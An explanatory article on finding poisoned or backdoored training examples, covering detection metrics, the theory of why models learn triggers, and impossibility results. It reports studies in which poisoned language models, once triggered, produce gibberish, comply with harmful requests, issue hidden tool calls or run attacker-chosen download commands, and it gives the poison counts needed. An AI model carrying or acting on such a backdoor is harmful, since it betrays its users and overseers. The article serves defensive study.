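# Detecting poisoned or backdoored training examples without clean labelled data

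## Poisoned data, systematic errors and what the person cleaning the data knows

A machine-learning model's behaviour comes from its training set, the collection of examples an algorithm fits it to. For an image classifier, each example is a picture with a class label such as "horse" or "car". Training sets range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of examples. Nobody looks through them all, and some are bad. For example, a website may stamp its logo on every photo it hosts, a broken sensor may report the same number for a week, or somebody may slip in pictures that will make the model misbehave later.

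Data cleaning means finding bad examples and dealing with them. This would be an ordinary classification problem if a large part of the dataset were already marked as good or bad. But checking examples by hand is slow and expensive, so the person cleaning the data usually has very few marked examples or none.

### Random and systematic errors

*Repairing Systematic Outliers by Learning Clean Subspaces in VAEs* (Eduardo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides corruption into random and systematic errors. Random errors affect each example independently. With zero-mean sensor noise, for example, knowing the error in one reading doesn't help predict the error in the next. Systematic errors come from the same transformation, or nearly the same one, repeated across many examples. They include watermarks, pixels stuck at a default value, a constant offset in a sensor's readings, and one category that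 someone consistently labels as another. A person who has seen a few of these errors can predict the rest, and so can a flexible model, so it tends to learn them as if they were features of the subject.

This happens in well-known datasets. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that about a fifth of its horse pictures had a source tag in the corner, which had gone unnoticed. They used a technique that highlights the pixels behind a classifier's decision, and for one older type of classifier those pixels lay on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures lowered that classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The classifier's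 test accuracy had been excellent, presumably because the test photos carried the same tags.

A neural network trained on the same photos did not rely on the tag, but it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the researchers' own software had added at the image borders to make the pictures square. Systematic errors can therefore enter after collection, too. *ImageNet*, a much larger image collection, has a similar problem. Watermarks in Chinese characters appear on pictures of the class "carton", and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a widely used network that relies on them.

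### Poisoned examples and backdoors

Poisoning is the deliberate version of the horse-tag problem, in which nobody meant any harm. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines poisoning broadly as an attack during the training stage. It dates the first known case to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for computer worms. A poisoned example is a training example that someone altered or inserted to change how the trained model behaves.

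Some attackers want to wreck the model, and its owner usually notices because accuracy collapses. Others want the wrong answer on one particular input. Still others plant a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. NIST credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to *BadNets* (2017). *BadNets* put a small patch on some of the training images and relabelled them as a chosen class, and the classifier learned to connect the patch with that class.

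Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write an ordinary example as a pair (x, y) of input and label. A poisoned one is (T(x), y′), where T applies the trigger and y′ is whatever label the attacker leaves on it. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned pairs divided by N, the size of the training set. A stated rate can refer to the whole set or to one class, and the difference can be large. CIFAR-10, a common benchmark of small pictures, has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, so 500 poisons in a single class make up 1% of the set and 10% of the class.

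In a dirty-label attack, the label y′ is wrong, and a person who looks at the picture and the label together has a decent chance of catching it. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only the input and leaves the correct label in place. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) treats a label as clean if a person labelling the example would have chosen it. NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples but suit settings where the attacker can submit data and somebody else labels it. Malware collections are one such setting.

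The terms "clean-label attack" and "clean labelled data" are easy to confuse. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples have correct class labels. Clean labelled data consists of examples that somebody has checked and marked as free of corruption. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images have class labels such as "frog", but no labels that show whether an image has been tampered with.

A backdoor with a fixed trigger is a systematic error that somebody introduced on purpose, so a method that finds watermarks may well find it too. The method may miss attacks that tailor the trigger to each image, because they leave no single visible pattern to look for.

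### Three states of knowledge

Detection methods differ most in what the person cleaning the data must know beforehand. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences roughly by this requirement.

When nothing is verified, the person cleaning the data has a dataset, its class labels and perhaps a model trained on it, any of which could be corrupt. The detection method has to rely on a general assumption, for instance that corrupted examples are a minority and look unusual in some respect. Han and colleagues complain that such methods tend to discard a lot of good data to catch the bad.

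*A few examples are known to be clean.* These form a clean reference set. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 images per class by default, or 300 for CIFAR-10. The defender does not know whether the rest of the data was poisoned, how much of it was, what kind of attack was used, or which class was the target. The reference set shows what normal data looks like but contains no examples of the corruption.

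*A few examples are marked clean and a few corrupted.* Eduardo and colleagues suggest labelling about ten examples per type of systematic error, often less than 2% of the data. Han and colleagues use only 22 images by default: two clean ones from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two confirmed poisons. Two separate questions are how large such a set has to be and what happens if a poison slips into the part marked clean.

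These categories leave out some unstated assumptions about what the user knows. When Yang and colleagues compared detectors, they listed SPECTRE among those that need no clean examples, but gave it the target class and the exact number of poisoned examples, neither of which is known for a real dataset. Eduardo and colleagues assume the user already knows that systematic errors are present and can recognise them on sight. Methods described as needing no clean data can therefore differ in what else the user must know.

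### What a detector does

A detector takes as input the training set, any verified examples, and often a model trained on the training set. It gives each example x a score A(x), where a higher score means x is more suspicious, and flags every example whose score is at least a threshold γ. Lowering γ catches more corrupted examples but also flags more good ones.

The simplest way to handle a flagged example is to remove it and retrain the model on the rest. A more ambitious option, if the example x is a corrupted version of some original, is to repair it by producing something close to that original, such as the photo without the black square. Repair keeps the example, which is very useful when a third of the dataset has the same defect. It makes less sense for a poison that an attacker inserted from scratch, because there may be no original to recover. A person can also inspect the flagged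 examples and decide case by case, but this is only practical if the list is short and a decent share of it is really corrupt.

### True and false positive rates, precision and a worked example

Call a flagged example that is corrupt a true positive (TP) and a flagged example that is clean a false positive (FP). Unflagged examples are false negatives (FN) if corrupt and true negatives (TN) if clean. The standard measures follow:

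- True positive rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of corrupted examples that the detector flags.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of clean examples that it flags by mistake.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are right.

The true positive rate is calculated only from corrupt examples and the false positive rate only from clean ones, so neither depends on the sizes of the groups. Precision is calculated from both groups, so it depends heavily on how rare the corruption is. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, show this with 20 examples and a classifier with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. Its precision is 0.6 with ten positives and ten negatives, but the same rates give a precision of 0.33 with five positives and fifteen negatives.

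Twenty examples is too few to be realistic. On 50,000 images of which 500 are poisoned, a detector with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 2% flags 495 poisoned images and 990 of the 49,500 clean ones, so a third of the flagged images are poisoned. The last two rows of the table below show the same detector with fewer poisoned images.

| Poisons among 50,000 images | Poisons flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
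|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 990 | 33% |
| 50 | about 50 | 999 | about 5% |
| 5 | about 5 | about 1,000 | about 0.5% |

Even the result in the last row is acceptable for removal, because the poisons are gone and 2% of the good data is lost with them. It is impractical for inspection, because someone would have to look at about 200 clean images for each poison. For half the flagged images to be poisons when there are only five, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. The person cleaning the data does not know which row applies.

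These rates are realistic for a good detector. Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' detector caught an average of 99.71% of poisons and wrongly flagged 1.96% of clean images. It guards against the worst case by first checking whether any class looks suspicious, and it flagged nothing on unpoisoned data. But this check also concentrates the false positives in the suspicious classes. In one attack that the paper describes in detail, 500 poisons were in a class of 5,000 images, and the check marked only that class as suspicious. The false positive rate for this attack averaged 2.44%, or about 1,200 clean images. If the check marked only that class in every run, all of these came from its 4,500 clean images, so the class lost more than a quarter of its good data.

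The base rate also affected Han and colleagues' results. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, their method found over 480 on average in each of nine settings, but between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean. They call this percentage a false positive rate, but its denominator is the number of removed images, so it is one minus precision. By the definition above, their false positive rate was between about 0.5% and 1%. Comparing detectors across papers therefore requires checking which denominator each paper uses.

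### Average precision

All three measures depend on the choice of threshold. Average precision doesn't, because it scores the whole ranking. To compute it, we sort the examples from most to least suspicious. For each corrupted example, we calculate what fraction of the list, from the top through that example, is corrupted, and then we average these fractions. A ranking that puts every corrupted example ahead of every clean one scores 1. If there are two corrupted examples, ranked 1st and 4th, the fractions are 1 and 1/2, so the average precision is 0.75.

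A detector that scores examples at random gets an average precision about equal to the share of corrupted examples, so the baseline changes with the dataset. Saito and Rehmsmeier had already shown that this baseline rises and falls with the share of positives, so Eduardo and colleagues are not quite right to prefer average precision on the grounds that it is insensitive to imbalance between clean and corrupted examples. On clothing pictures of which 35% were corrupt, one of the weaker methods that Eduardo and colleagues tested scored 0.36, about the same as random scoring would.

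"About" has an exact form. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, derive the expected value for a random order. For a full list of N examples with m corrupted, their formula reduces to

(m − 1)/(N − 1) + (N − m) · H / (N(N − 1)), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

With 500 poisoned examples in a dataset of 50,000, this gives 1.02%, close to the actual share of 1%. With five, it gives 0.03%, which is three times the actual share of 0.01% but still very small.

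### Attack success rate

Flags and rankings describe the data, but a model's owner mostly wants to know whether the backdoor still works. The attack success rate measures this as the share of test inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Testers leave out inputs that already belong to the attacker's class, since a correct model would give that output anyway. They also report accuracy on normal inputs, because a model that no longer works properly can also have a low attack success rate.

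After Yang and colleagues removed the flagged CIFAR-10 images and retrained, the average attack success rate was 0.54%. To check that this wasn't just the effect of training on fewer images, they instead removed the same number from each class at random, and the rate stayed at about 94%.

A defence doesn't always need to catch every poison. On Tiny ImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes, Han and colleagues removed only 126 of 250 poisons on average, but this reduced the successes of an attack aimed at a single test image from 6 in 20 trials to 2. The number of trials is small, but the result fits the idea that an attack needs enough of its poisons to remain in the training set. A defence can also achieve a low success rate by removing far more data than necessary. Against another attack, on CIFAR-10, their method and an older defence called EPIC both cut the success rate to 5%, but their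 method removed about 900 images while EPIC removed about 20,000, two fifths of the training set.

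## Why models learn repeated corruption

Suppose a sensor measures the same temperature 10,000 times, and each reading has an independent random error of about 1 degree. The errors mostly cancel, so the average is off by only about 1/√10,000, or 0.01 degrees. Now suppose a fault also adds 20 degrees to 5% of the readings. These errors are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel, and they shift the average by 1 degree. Taking ten times as many readings doesn't reduce this shift if the fault still affects 5% of them. In general, the sum of n independent random errors grows like √n, while the sum of n identical errors grows like n.

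When a neural network trains, each example pushes its weights slightly in some direction. Pushes from independent errors mostly cancel, but those from corrupted examples that share a watermark add up. Faulty readings can only distort an average, because it is a single number, whereas a network has many weights and can keep the correct rule for ordinary inputs while learning a second rule that applies only when the watermark is present. A large network can also memorise individual random errors, but this doesn't help it predict the labels of new inputs.

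Language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), tolerate a lot of independent noise. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) reports that when 5% of the training data was random noise, the prediction loss rose by only 0.2%, and that training didn't collapse even at 20%.

The general damage that corruption does depends on its share of the data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained matched language models with and without poisoned text and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on clean documents. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C·εᵃ, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are fitted numbers that change with model size and training time. These experiments used no trigger. A backdoor depends on the amount of poison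 differently, and a simple linear classifier shows why.

### A trigger in an unused dimension

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) works out mathematically when a backdoor is possible. Its simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results, and answers + if the total is positive and − if it is negative. The inputs have d dimensions, but the clean data fills only s of them.

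Suppose each picture has three pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the third pixel is black in every clean picture. Here d = 3 and s = 2. The correct label is + if the first pixel is brighter than the second, and − otherwise. The weights (1, −1, 0) give the score x₁ − x₂, which classifies every clean picture correctly. The weights (1, −1, 5) give the same score on clean pictures, because the third weight is multiplied by zero. If the trigger is a white third pixel, x₃ = 1, the second set of weights gives x₁ − x₂ + 5, which is at least 4, so every picture with the trigger is classified as +.

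The general case works the same way. The trigger adds a vector η at right angles to all the clean data. Let w* be a correct weight vector that lies within the clean dimensions, and replace it with w* + cη for some number c:

- On a clean input x, the score is w*·x + c(η·x) = w*·x, the same as before.
- On the triggered input x + η, the score is w*·x + c‖η‖².

If the clean inputs are bounded, a large enough c makes the second score positive for every x. The classifier then labels all clean data correctly and mislabels every triggered input whose true label is −.

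Testing on clean pictures cannot distinguish the two sets of weights. They differ on the poisoned training examples, which (1, −1, 0) gets wrong and (1, −1, 5) gets right. A learner that minimises its training error will therefore end up with weights like (1, −1, 5).

Manoj and Blum also show that if d is large enough compared with s, a randomly chosen direction works as a trigger because it lies almost entirely in the unused dimensions. The attacker then doesn't need to know what the clean data looks like. The same reasoning may explain why models learn accidental errors so easily, since a watermark or a stuck pixel can fall outside the normal variation of the data without anyone designing it to.

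### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum generalise the idea of unused room with a quantity they call memorisation capacity. Let H be the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from, h* the correct classifier, and D the distribution of clean inputs. The memorisation capacity of H on top of h* is the largest k for which there are k non-overlapping, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k with the following property. For every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, each +1 or −1, some classifier ĥ in H satisfies both

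ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and Pr[ĥ(x) = h*(x)] = 1 for x drawn from D.

It is the number of extra groups of inputs that the learner could label in any way while still labelling real data correctly. For the linear classifiers above, it is at least d − s, so each unused dimension lets the classifier learn at least one more arbitrary rule.

For a backdoor, the only sets that count are those an attacker can produce by adding an allowed trigger to inputs that don't belong to the target class. With the capacity measured on these sets, Manoj and Blum prove two theorems:

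- If the capacity is at least 1, a successful backdoor attack exists. If it is at least k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once.
- If the capacity is 0, no backdoor attack can succeed.

Within their framework, a nonzero capacity is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a backdoor.

It is zero for linear classifiers if the clean data fills a whole convex region. For example, if the data points fill a disc and a line through the centre separates + from −, the learner would have to rotate the line to give a triggered input the wrong label. Any rotation would misclassify the clean points in the wedge that the line sweeps over. In the three-pixel example, the backdoor would disappear if the third pixel took all brightness values in clean pictures of both classes, because fitting the clean data would then require the third weight to be zero.

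Clean data that fills the input space doesn't always prevent a backdoor, though. In another of the paper's examples, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the classifier can switch between + and − only a limited number of times. If the true rule leaves at least two switches unused, the learner can use two of them to flip the label at a single point, which has zero probability under the clean data. Here the classifier's flexibility makes the backdoor possible, and neural networks are very flexible.

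The framework has only two labels, and it assumes that some classifier in H fits the clean and poisoned examples together without error and that the learner looks for one that does. With more information, a learner can detect the poisoning. Suppose it is known that every clean example lies at least a distance γ from the correct boundary, and that the trigger moves an input by at most γ. The learner can then consider only classifiers with that margin. A poisoned input and its original have opposite labels, so they would have to be at least 2γ apart, but the trigger moves the input by at most γ. With enough poisons in the training set, no classifier with that margin fits, which shows that something is wrong with the data.

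### Why the number of poisons matters

The three-pixel example also shows why the size of the clean dataset can be irrelevant. The attacker takes m pictures whose correct label is −, turns the third pixel white and labels them +. Suppose the first two weights stay at 1 and −1, and training settles on the smallest third weight that fits all the poisoned pictures. That weight is just above the largest gap x₂ − x₁ among them, so the backdoor fails on a new triggered picture only if its gap is larger than that. Because the new picture and the m poisoned ones come from the same distribution, the chance that the new one has the largest gap of all m + 1 is 1/(m + 1).

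With 99 poisons, the backdoor fails on 1% of such pictures on average. This holds with 10,000 clean pictures or 10 million, because the third pixel is black in every clean picture, so they don't constrain the third weight.

Manoj and Blum's general bound has the same feature. Suppose the attacker wants the backdoor to fail on at most a share ε of triggered inputs, and wants the whole attack to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. Then a number of poisons of the order of

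(VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε

is enough, however many clean examples the learner collects. VC(H), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible H is, and memorisation capacity can never exceed it. As the clean dataset grows, the poisoning rate can shrink towards zero without weakening the attack.

However, the bound grows with VC(H), which is usually larger for larger models, so it gives no reason to expect the same number of poisons to work on both small and large networks.

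The share of poisoned examples matters again if clean data varies along the trigger's direction. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a model of this kind exactly. Their clean data varies randomly in every direction, and their classifier is linear with an added quadratic unit. Training on clean data gives the quadratic unit a weight of zero. Adding a few poisoned examples makes the weight nonzero, and the unit then detects the trigger. Clean accuracy falls by an amount only on the order of the poisoning rate squared.

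The trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as the poisoning rate to the power −1/2 without this detector unit, and to the power −1/4 when the unit is aligned with the trigger. If the poisoning rate falls by a factor of 10,000, the plain linear model needs a trigger 100 times stronger, but the model with the detector needs one only 10 times stronger. On simulated data based on images of handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned, the same trigger succeeded 97% of the time with the detector and 15% without it.

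Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for why a nearly fixed number of poisoned examples has been enough to backdoor language models. It explains the finding only partly, because under their formula a trigger of fixed strength still has less effect as the poisoning rate falls. Their model also assumes unlimited data, so it can't include the number of poisoned examples.

### 250 documents in up to 260 billion tokens

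Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard recipe for using computing power efficiently, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. With three runs per setting, there were 72 models in all.

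The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a visible breakdown. The increase was over 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. This was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 5% of random noise mentioned earlier hardly affected the model trained on it, although 5% is about 30,000 times the poisoned share in the largest model's data. The gibberish in a backdoor is also random, but it always follows the same trigger.

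They found the same pattern in other settings. In one, they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another, they fine-tuned a chat model (trained it further on a small dataset) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

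The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on how the model is trained, however. When GPT-3.5-turbo was fine-tuned to switch languages, lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, raised the number needed for an 80% success rate from 20 to 90. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training batch also raised it, perhaps because the model then takes fewer separate steps on poisoned data.

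*SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs with a backdoor that makes a 4-billion-parameter model issue a hidden tool call (a request to run an outside program). The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. From about 1,000 examples, it often did. Adding clean data didn't prevent this, but it did confine the behaviour to prompts with the trigger. When there was at least as much clean data as poison, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

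### A backdoor that survives clean training

Souly and colleagues left open whether such backdoors survive the later stages of training that turn a raw language model into a product, and whether more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), from UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Anthropic and other institutions, studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

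One study trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the Qwen3 design, on 100 billion tokens each at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. It then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script chosen by the attacker.

The agent made 32 attempts at each test prompt, and the attack counted as successful if at least one attempt contained the attacker's command. This measure reflects that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, but it gives much higher success rates than a single attempt would. If the command appeared independently in 2% of attempts, the attack would count as successful on about 48% of prompts.

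One trigger was ordinary text, a file path containing a company's name. The other was a string that doesn't occur in normal writing. The table shows the success rates after all the clean training, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | Ordinary text, 32 attempts | Ordinary text, single attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
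| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

The runs behind these averages varied widely. For the middle model and the ordinary trigger, the 32-attempt rate was 24% in one run and 84% in another. The two triggers are also hard to compare because they were tested on different prompts. The file path appeared in setup requests, where running a script is natural, while the rare string appeared in unrelated tasks.

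Clean training hardly weakened the backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time after fine-tuning on example conversations and tasks, 91.3% after training on human preferences, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they matched unpoisoned models on tests of general ability.

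Souly and colleagues had seen the opposite in a smaller experiment. When they trained their poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model to answer German questions in English, the language-switching backdoor almost vanished. But that training directly contradicted the backdoor's behaviour, whereas Hu and colleagues suggest that ordinary training in tool use doesn't correct the learned link between trigger and command, so the link survives.

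### Do the two findings conflict?

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks need a near-constant number of poisoned examples regardless of model size, while Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. These findings need not conflict, because the experiments varied different things. In their main runs, Hu and colleagues gave every model the same poisoned text and the same amount of clean text, so only model size changed. In their main comparison, Souly and colleagues used more clean text for larger models.

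Both results would follow if larger models learn from fewer examples and extra clean text slightly weakens a backdoor. The two effects would then roughly cancel when model and dataset grow together. Souly and colleagues similarly explain why their results are compatible with Bowen and colleagues' 2024 finding that larger models are easier to poison.

"Near-constant" is also a rough description. Since 100 documents failed and 250 worked at every model size, the minimum could differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5, which could easily hide a moderate advantage for larger models.

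The papers disagree about whether 250 documents are enough, and the answer seems to depend on the behaviour. Hu and colleagues' main runs used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also ran some tests with fixed numbers of poisoned documents, giving larger models more clean text. The results for the rare-string trigger, again with 32 attempts, were as follows.

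| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the ordinary trigger, 250 poisoned documents had no effect at any of the three model sizes. That number is enough to make a raw language model produce gibberish, but here the agent has to produce a specific command after several stages of clean training. The content of the poison also matters. In the main runs, a different kind of poisoned text in the same quantity reached only 3.2% on the largest model with the ordinary trigger.

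Each entry in this table comes from a single run, and the bottom row shows no sensible trend, so we can't tell from it whether the required number of poisoned examples stays constant for this harder behaviour. There is good evidence for a near-constant number for simple behaviours and for fine-tuning, but none yet for agents.

Adding more clean data is therefore a poor defence against a backdoor, but removing only some of the poisoned documents may work. If an attack needs more than 100 poisoned documents and the attacker planted 250, a filter that removes 60% of them is enough. If the attacker planted 2,500, the filter has to remove 96%. Poisoned text is also a tiny share of the data. In the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 260 million clean tokens, more than 600 for every poisoned token in the set.

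## Why every detector needs an assumption

A filter needs a rule for telling poisoned examples from clean ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can get this rule from the training data alone.

### Triggers and natural features

Their argument has three steps:

1. A trigger is a feature that predicts a label. A feature here is any function that takes an input and returns 1 if some property is present and 0 if it isn't. "Contains cat ears" is a feature, and so is "has a red square in the corner".
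2. Natural data also contains features that predict a label strongly, including rare ones.
3. Without knowledge of how clean data is distributed or how the attack works, nothing in the dataset marks one such feature as planted and another as natural.

To support the second step, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels. Classifiers trained on the result tended to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on a picture of something else. But a real collection could easily include cats in hats. Suppose two people have identical datasets, but an attacker added the hats in one and cat owners put the hats on their cats in the other. A detector that works only from the dataset gives both people the same answer, so it is wrong for one of them.

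The pasted hats probably left editing traces that a detector could find. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that more careful editing, or an image generator, could make the pictures look unmodified.

Some triggers don't require any tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture is enough to make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball". In CIFAR-10, adding antlers to other animals makes a classifier more likely to answer "deer".

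Classical robust statistics assumes that clean data follows a known kind of distribution, such as a bell curve, which makes points far from the centre suspicious, but nobody has a comparable formula for the distribution of photographs.

### Knowing the clean distribution is not enough

Universal detection is impossible even with an exact description of the clean data. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove this in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* for a detector that receives N training examples and the clean distribution P₀, and only has to decide whether the set as a whole contains poison. The attacker's examples come from another distribution, P_b, which overlaps with P₀ by at most a share β. The detector must achieve an average error of α for every such pair of distributions.

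If there are infinitely many possible inputs, no detector can guarantee an error below 1/2, which is the error of a coin flip. If there are |X| possible inputs, N must be at least about

√(β · |X| · ln(1/(2α))).

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean images are drawn uniformly from all |X| possible images, and the attacker draws from a secret fraction β of them. Every poisoned image is then also a possible clean image, so the only clue is that the attacker's images start to repeat sooner. Repeats become likely only when N is around √(β|X|), for the same reason that in a group of just 23 people, two probably share a birthday.

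For CIFAR-10 images, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the bound is over 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples. For Iris, a very small table of flower measurements, it is about ten.

This is a worst-case result. For each detector, there is a clean distribution and an attack that defeat it, but these may look nothing like real photographs and real attacks. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios, and conclude that a detector must assume something about the data or the attacker.

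Detection is harder when the attacker trains the model rather than only supplying data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed under standard cryptographic assumptions that such an attacker can hide a backdoor in certain simple networks from any efficient test, even one with access to the weights and training data. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended undetectability to a large class of deep networks.

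### What the argument leaves open

The argument rules out only detectors that work without assumptions. A detector may still work under a stated assumption, which can be quite modest. Someone who knows that their photographers never put hats on cats can treat the hats as evidence of tampering. Records of where each example came from can also help, for instance if every hat picture came from the same account.

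Whether a feature was planted may also not matter much. The source tag on PASCAL VOC's horse pictures was an accident, but anyone relying on the classifier would have wanted to know about it. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly argue that if a natural feature affects the model more strongly than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, so there is no reason to design a defence to find the planted one instead.

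This reply works better for inspection than for automatic removal. Removing every picture with a planted red square does little harm, but doing the same for tennis balls would delete most of the tennis-ball class.

### Assumptions in use and how they fail

Many detectors assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples lie apart in a network's representations. These detectors look for outliers or separate clusters in the representations. The assumption holds for many standard attacks, but an attacker who knows about the defence can design poisons that violate it.

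Other detectors assume the trigger has a certain form, such as a small size or a particular shape. A hat used as a trigger violates this assumption without looking suspicious.

A third group of detectors assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. This is plausible for a dirty-label attack, because the labels are wrong. In a clean-label attack, however, a poisoned example can be a correctly labelled picture of a frog, which is still useful for training. Khaddaj and colleagues tested a defence of this type, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, on CIFAR-10. Against dirty-label attacks, accuracy on triggered images was within about one percentage point of accuracy on normal ones. Against one clean-label attack, accuracy was 86% on normal images but 71% on triggered ones.

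Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a given feature, measured by how strongly it favours their label, when the training set contains k other examples with that feature. The feature's strength at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more such example helps. They assume that the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature found in equally many examples.

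The attack's success justifies the assumption. A model trained without poison rarely gives triggered inputs the attacker's label, so g(0) is low, but one trained with all p poisoned examples usually does, so g(p) is high. The strength must therefore be at least (g(p) − g(0))/p for some number of poisoned examples between 0 and p.

Even if poisoned examples differ from clean ones somewhere, the difference may not appear where the detector measures it. Khaddaj and colleagues checked their assumption in eight settings by training 100,000 models per setting on random parts of CIFAR-10. They computed the chance that a random poisoned image had a higher estimated strength than a random clean one. It was at least 97% in seven settings but only 61% in the eighth, where guessing would give 50%. In that setting, a random half of the data already contained so many poisoned images that adding one more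 made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Using random subsets of 30% instead raised the figure to 99%. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, but someone cleaning real data wouldn't know this.

### Certified defences

A certified defence doesn't look for poisoned examples. It guarantees that a given prediction stays the same however an attacker changes a limited number of training examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this by voting:

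1. A fixed function of each example, such as the sum of its pixel values, assigns it to one of k separate parts of the training set.
2. A separate classifier trains on each part.
3. The classifiers vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

Inserting or deleting an example changes one part, so it can change only one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction stays the same after up to about (n₁ − n₂)/2 insertions or deletions, rounded down. With 35 votes for "frog" and 12 for "cat", the limit is 11. Altering an existing image counts as a deletion plus an insertion.

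The guarantee requires no clean data and also covers backdoors. However, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) limits this protection to triggers that don't already work without poisoning. A tennis ball would therefore still work as a trigger, because it doesn't depend on poisoned data.

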